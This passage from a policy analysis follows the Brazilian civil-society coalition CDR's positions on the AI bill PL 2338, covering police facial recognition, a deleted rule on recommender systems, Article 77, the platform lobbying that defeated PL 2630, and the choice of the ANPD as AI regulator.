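CDR also objects that the permitted uses would fall into a "limbo". The bill does not give them a risk level or say which of the duties for high-risk systems apply to them. A network of cameras that scans a whole city might therefore not need an impact assessment, although software that selects university applicants would. A 2025 Justice Ministry ordinance applies to police systems, and Lannes and Furuya's *Portaria MJSP nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil* examines whether state and city projects comply with it. However, the ministry can revoke the ordinance without Congress's approval.

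### Arrests and their value

The police defend the technology mainly by citing arrest numbers. Bahia's security secretariat says facial recognition has helped locate 6,446 wanted people since 2019, including 2,060 in 2025 and 2,000 in 2026 by mid-October. In Maranhão it contributed to 105 arrests and the recovery of 85 vehicles between January and October, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender 105 pessoas no Maranhão em 2026* (2026). Espírito Santo had recorded 104 alerts and arrested 40 fugitives from other states by August, Coutinho reported in *Reconhecimento facial já ajudou a prender 40 foragidos de outros estados* (2026). If both figures cover the same months, more than a third of the alerts led to an arrest, a far higher share than at Feira de Santana in 2019.

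Judges had ordered the police to find these people, and a total ban would prevent some of those arrests. The Senate's exceptions follow a similar logic, allowing police to look for particular suspects, fugitives or missing people, or to respond to a serious crime in progress. Article 13 also requires the use to be proportionate, strictly necessary, non-discriminatory and under judicial control. The responsible official must review the software's match, but the text doesn't say this must happen before officers stop anyone. In Salvador in 2021, police tracked a man named Davi across 15 metro stations and stopped him before comparing his identity card with the wanted man's picture.

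Arrest totals also don't show how many of these people the police would have caught without the cameras. Bahia's security secretary, Marcelo Werner, credited the recent results partly to the hiring of 11,000 police officers, forensic experts and firefighters, so the cameras' contribution is hard to isolate. The state's count doesn't include false alerts or wrongful stops.

Studies of crime rates are less favourable to the police. Nunes cited one that compared changes in crime over time to isolate the effect of Smart Sampa's cameras and found no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators. Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades* reports that a researcher from O Panóptico, CESeC's monitoring project, said much the same about Bahia between 2019 and 2022. CESeC campaigns for a ban, so independent replication would be valuable. A result that isn't significant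 can also hide a small effect. But the burden of proof should fall on the governments that pay for the cameras. When São Paulo was planning Smart Sampa, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira's *Nota de repúdio à Plataforma de Videomonitoramento Smart Sampa* (2022) put the cost at R$70 million a year and objected that nobody had proved a benefit. By 2025, according to Nunes, the programme cost R$10 million a month.

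Some of the ban's supporters would accept limited use. André Fernandes of IP.rec told Brasil de Fato in December 2024 that police should use facial recognition only with a judge's authorisation and a basis in law. Nunes asked deputies for a general prohibition, but also proposed that any exceptional use require a specific law and meet the duties for high-risk systems, including independent audits. Pacheco's bill already required a specific law for such use.

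## Recommender systems, platform rules and data protection

PL 2338 lost its main rule on social media, which classified some recommender systems as high risk, a few days before the Senate vote. These systems select and rank what each platform user sees. The rule was in the text Gomes read to the committee on 28 November 2024, but on 5 December the committee approved a version without it. That version also dropped two passages on "information integrity" and added an article that leaves the regulation of online content to another law. CDR has asked deputies to restore the recommender rule.

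### What the deleted rule covered

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) sets out the wording it wants restored in its August 2025 brief on risk classification. The wording covers systems that internet companies use to curate, spread, recommend and distribute content on a large scale and with a significant degree of automation. It applies only to systems that aim to maximise people's engagement and time on the service, and that are capable of creating significant risks to free expression, access to information and other fundamental rights.

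A video app whose feed learns what keeps each teenager watching would probably have met these conditions, while a newspaper website whose editors choose the front page would not. The video company could have kept its feed but would have had to assess the feed's effects on people's rights and take steps against discriminatory bias.

The condition about the system's aim was a weakness, since a company could say that its feed tries to show relevant posts and that longer visits are a side effect. In the same brief, CDR wants to delete "with the purpose of" from the bans in Article 13 because intentions are hard to prove, and the recommender rule needs the same correction. As Article 13 stands, CDR argues, a tool that can generate child sexual abuse material stays legal if nobody created it for that purpose.

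CDR defends the rule by pointing out that platforms rely on AI to moderate content, and that these tools work less well in some languages and can discriminate or influence behaviour, with children and older people especially at risk. It says none of this amounts to regulating platforms. But the rule is about recommending and distributing posts, not moderation, which means removing or restricting them. By conflating the two, CDR makes it easier for opponents to call the rule censorship.

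### Who wanted it removed

Senators Marcos Rogério (the opposition leader), Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas proposed the deletion, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Gomes agreed with them and rejected two amendments that would have kept or reworded the rule. He called the rule excessively generic and said its imprecision could have undesirable effects, including on free expression. The phrase about significant risks is vague, but that was a reason to define it better.

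Gomes also rejected a narrower amendment on the large-scale distribution of content by services that minors can use. He said Article 13 already protected children by banning systems meant to produce sexual abuse material. That ban does not cover a feed that keeps a 12-year-old awake or shows her videos about self-harm.

On 3 December, before the rule was deleted, CDR member Data Privacy Brasil blamed traditional industry and the big platforms for attempts to weaken the text, including the push to delete this rule, in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Reporters Without Borders made a similar accusation after the committee vote, according to Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), a report by the news site Núcleo. Núcleo's sources in the Senate said it was common knowledge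 that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. When Núcleo asked who had visited the Senate on 3–5 December, the security department refused to release the names, citing the LGPD. The Chamber of Deputies answers such requests, so the LGPD, which CDR had campaigned for, does not appear to require the Senate's refusal.

### Information integrity and Article 77

The bill defines information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem that gives people reliable, diverse, accurate and timely information. Under the November text, regulators would have considered the danger to information integrity, free expression, democracy and political pluralism when deciding whether a new use was high risk. Article 31 would also have made developers of generative AI look for foreseeable risks and reduce them before selling a product. Gomes deleted both passages, citing free expression,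 although Article 31 also covered fundamental rights in general and the environment.

Rogério asked the committee who would have the power to decide what was reliable or accurate, and warned of a "ministry of truth". His objection is stronger against letting an official judge people's posts than against making developers test their own products. Earlier in the same meeting, Senator Humberto Costa had defended information integrity, arguing that it concerned those who produce information with AI, not those who spread it, and that a customer who pays for an AI-written article should get accurate facts. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, a supporter of the bill, told Núcleo that specialists had no common understanding of the concept.

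The new Article 77 came from an amendment by Rogério (2024), *Emenda Nº (ao PL 2338/2023)*. It allows only "specific legislation" to regulate the circulation of online content where this may affect free expression, expressly including the use of AI to moderate and recommend posts. Rogério relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires any restriction on expression to have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. He concluded that regulators should not restrict speech through their own rules.

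His reasoning works for rules that restrict speech, but a duty to study the effects of a feed does not, and PL 2338 would itself be a law passed by Congress. Article 77 may do more lasting damage to CDR's aims than the deletion did. Regulators can still add uses to the high-risk list, but they probably couldn't add recommender systems without a separate law. CDR's August brief does not mention Article 77. If deputies restored the recommender rule and left Article 77 unchanged, the two provisions would conflict.

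Brasil de Fato reported that these changes were part of a deal between the government and the opposition. In return, the committee approved the bill without a recorded vote, and Gomes kept information integrity among the bill's founding principles. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, called the deleted text somewhat confusing and said the principle had survived.

André Fernandes of IP.rec said Gomes's pro-Bolsonaro base had pressed for the deletions. He thought the deletions diluted the bill further but might make no difference in the end, because the principle remained. That seems too optimistic, since CDR had attacked PL 21/2020 for offering principles without duties. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, listed the deletions and Article 77 under "possible setbacks", but still urged the Senate to pass the bill.

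### From opposing the "Fake News bill" to supporting it

Brazil had no specific law of the kind Article 77 requires. The nearest candidate was PL 2630/2020, the "Fake News bill", which had stalled in the Chamber in 2023. CDR had once criticized the bill.

In September 2020, after the Senate had passed PL 2630, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) asked deputies in its paper *PL 2630* to remove two parts of the bill. The first required messaging apps to keep records of who had forwarded widely shared messages. A journalist who forwarded a false story to expose it would appear in the same records as the people who had invented it, and might have to explain herself in court. The second required platforms to identify users in a range of situations, including after a simple complaint. CDR argued that this would give companies more personal data for the targeted distribution that helps disinformation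 spread. It also thought the rule broke the LGPD's principle of collecting as little data as possible.

In a May 2020 note, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) predicted that platforms would remove too much lawful material if they were liable for users' posts. It preferred to make platforms publish more about their decisions, and that September it asked for reports on how they used algorithms. CDR had therefore called for scrutiny of automated systems four years before the Senate deleted the recommender rule.

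By 20 April 2023, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) wanted a quick vote. Its *Carta Aberta* (2023) argued that the platforms had done too little against disinformation during the 2022 election and before the attack on government buildings on 8 January 2023. A Chamber working group had already held 15 public hearings and heard more than 150 specialists. The letter said that anyone who asked for more time wanted to bury the debate.

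The bill had also changed. IDP (2023), a note from a law school in Brasília, describes four kinds of responsibility in the revised text by Orlando Silva, the rapporteur:

- a duty of care;
- joint liability for harm from posts that a platform took money to distribute;
- a duty to analyse and reduce systemic risks;
- responsibility in cases of imminent risk of serious harm.

The duty on systemic risks suited CDR best because it focused on how a service works rather than on individual posts. The duty of care, however, could encourage the excessive removal that CDR had predicted in 2020. The April letter partly acknowledged this risk by warning against leaving moderation to the platforms alone, rejecting "surveillance" mechanisms and saying that the bill could still be improved. Despite the risk, CDR apparently preferred the bill to having no law.

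### How the platforms fought PL 2630

Lobbyists for technology companies and their associations entered the Chamber at least 203 times between February and June 2023, according to Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025). One of the most frequent visitors was Rebeca Mota of the Digital Citizenship Institute, which industry associations support. File metadata from April 2022 show that she wrote at least 12 amendments that deputies then presented as their own. Some would have reduced the platforms' transparency duties and removed their joint liability for advertising, changes largely unrelated to protecting users from censorship.

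Meta won over the evangelical caucus with a printed document claiming that the bill could lead platforms to remove Bible verses. One of its examples was Leviticus 20:13, which prescribes death for sex between men. Sóstenes Cavalcante, an evangelical deputy who received the document, immediately proposed calling allies. The journalist Laís Martins (2025) recalls in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* that Google put a message against the bill on its Brazilian homepage and Meta bought a full-page newspaper advertisement.

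A website called "Censorship Scoreboard" published each deputy's position on the bill and urged the public to pressure supporters. It counted 236 deputies in favour and 193 against on 26 April, and 223 in favour and 228 against three days later. An ultraliberal news outlet owned the site and told deputies to announce their change of position on social media, so the figures measure public declarations made under pressure. They still help explain why the Chamber took the bill off its agenda on 2 May.

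The companies' claim that platforms would remove too much content was close to what CDR itself had argued in 2020, and it deserved an answer. The bill also had corporate support, including from the media group Globo, which lobbied for it once it included payments for journalism.

In a submission to a hearing held by the attorney general's office in January 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) asked Congress to take up PL 2630 again as the general law on online content. A later proposal, Bill 4691, would suit CDR much less. Latinoamérica21 criticizes it for leaving out transparency for recommendation algorithms, outside audits and researchers' access to data, and for reviving rules on identifying users.

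The companies were more discreet about the AI bill. According to Martins, they left the public arguments to sympathetic senators and experts because the earlier campaign had hurt their reputations.

### Election fakes, platform liability and children

Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of people, from campaigns in the 2024 municipal elections. Zenaide Maia, one of the senators working on PL 2338, told the committee that someone had faked her face and voice to ask mayors for something, and that some of the mayors had believed it.

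The Senate text requires AI-generated content to carry an identifier that helps people check its authenticity or origin. This will do little against someone who uses a foreign tool that doesn't add one, and Article 77 leaves the spread of fakes to another law. CDR's 2020 proposals on election content would require platforms to disclose who paid for an advertisement, how much it cost and which groups it targeted. These disclosures would expose a paid deepfake but not one that people forward on a messaging app. CDR's opposition to traceability makes forwarded deepfakes harder to investigate, which it accepted in order to protect everyone else's private messages.

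CDR's view of platform liability has also changed. Article 19 of the Marco Civil generally made platforms liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. In 2020 CDR criticised PL 2630 for departing from that system. By 20 December 2024, while the Supreme Court was reviewing Article 19, CDR was praising Justice Luís Roberto Barroso's vote as a better balance between fundamental rights.

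In June 2025 the court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional. Itabira Online reported that the court finalized the wording of its ruling on 17 June 2026, confirming that platforms can be liable for illegal posts, especially when they fail to prevent or remove them. The ruling lets victims claim damages, but it does not set the general moderation rules that CDR asked Congress for in January 2025.

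Congress acted faster to protect children online. On 27 August 2025 the Senate passed PL 2628/2022, the child protection law known as ECA Digital. It requires companies to design products with children's best interests in mind and to give children the highest level of privacy by default, according to Human Rights Watch's *Brazil One Step Away from Protecting Children Online* (2025). In the AI debate that month, CDR named children among the people the recommender rule would protect and asked deputies to tighten the ban on abuse material. ECA Digital therefore meets part of CDR's concern, but it does not protect adults from harmful feeds.

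### Data protection and the choice of regulator

CDR treats the LGPD, which it helped to pass in 2018, as a minimum standard for later laws. It cited the principle of minimal collection when criticising PL 2630, and its August 2025 brief applies that principle to software that searches large data sets for patterns of criminal behaviour. CDR wants an amendment requiring police to anonymise the data where possible and to respect the LGPD's principles of purpose, adequacy, necessity and non-discrimination. The amendment would matter because the LGPD largely exempts data processing for public security.

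The ANPD, which enforces the LGPD, would also coordinate AI oversight under the Senate text. In 2022 CDR had asked for an independent regulator with its own budget but was unsure whether Brazil needed a new one. The case for independence is stronger now because the ANPD would have a role in supervising government systems, including those that decide on welfare benefits, and it might hesitate to confront ministers if it relied on their goodwill for staff and money.

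The ANPD would share this work with sector regulators, a cooperation council and a committee of experts through the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), which the bill creates. The Central Bank would supervise AI in banking, and the health regulator Anvisa would supervise diagnostic software. The ANPD would supervise AI in sectors that have no regulator, such as a clothing chain's recruitment software. It would also set procedures for impact assessments and rules on what companies must publish, and represent Brazil in international bodies on AI.

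Sector regulators already know the products and have powers to inspect and punish. Anvisa, the health regulator, can judge better than a data protection office whether a tool reads X-rays well. Zanatta and Rielli write that businesses also favoured this model because it avoided concentrating power in a new state agency. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, has argued that a general law leaves room for sector rules to develop.

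CDR accepts the arrangement. Paula Guedes told a human rights hearing on 3 December 2024 that a coordinating agency working with sector authorities would give the law "teeth" (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). In its August brief, CDR reassures deputies that sector authorities would keep the leading role in their own markets, that affected industries would have a say before regulators added a use to the high-risk list, and that the rules could allow a transition period.

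CDR may be too relaxed about the limits Gomes put on the ANPD's role in December 2024. If the Central Bank tolerated a discriminatory lending system, the ANPD could still enforce the LGPD, but it probably couldn't take over the case under the AI law. The bill makes the ANPD responsible for harmonising the regulators' work but gives it no clear way to correct a lenient regulator.

Social networks have no obvious sector regulator, so the ANPD would probably have supervised their recommender systems if the Senate had kept the rule. The ANPD is now gaining experience with platforms through ECA Digital. In December 2025 CGI.br answered an ANPD consultation on the new law and asked for clearer criteria for which services children are likely to use. It warned that without them the ANPD could burden services that children don't use.

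### Relations with the Lula government

President Lula's government has been an unreliable ally for CDR. It began working on social media regulation after the attack of January 2023, and officially it agreed with CDR that regulators should be able to add new uses to PL 2338's high-risk list. But the industry ministry argued that investors needed more legal certainty, and Zanatta and Rielli suspected that the government might have supported an attempt to weaken the regulators' power over the list. The government's leader in Congress also defended the deal that removed the passages on information integrity.

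Pressure from the United States then made regulation riskier for Brazil. In July 2025, after President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 50% on Brazilian goods, Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin met Meta, Google, Amazon, Apple and other companies. He was open to investment in data centres and said that Brazil "should not rush" to regulate big technology companies, Tech Policy Press reported. CDR's working group on platforms had proposed a different way to develop Brazilian technology in *Contribuições para a Consulta do CGI.br sobre Regulação de Plataformas Digitais* (2023), where it asked the state to make free and open technologies a permanent policy and prioritise their development.
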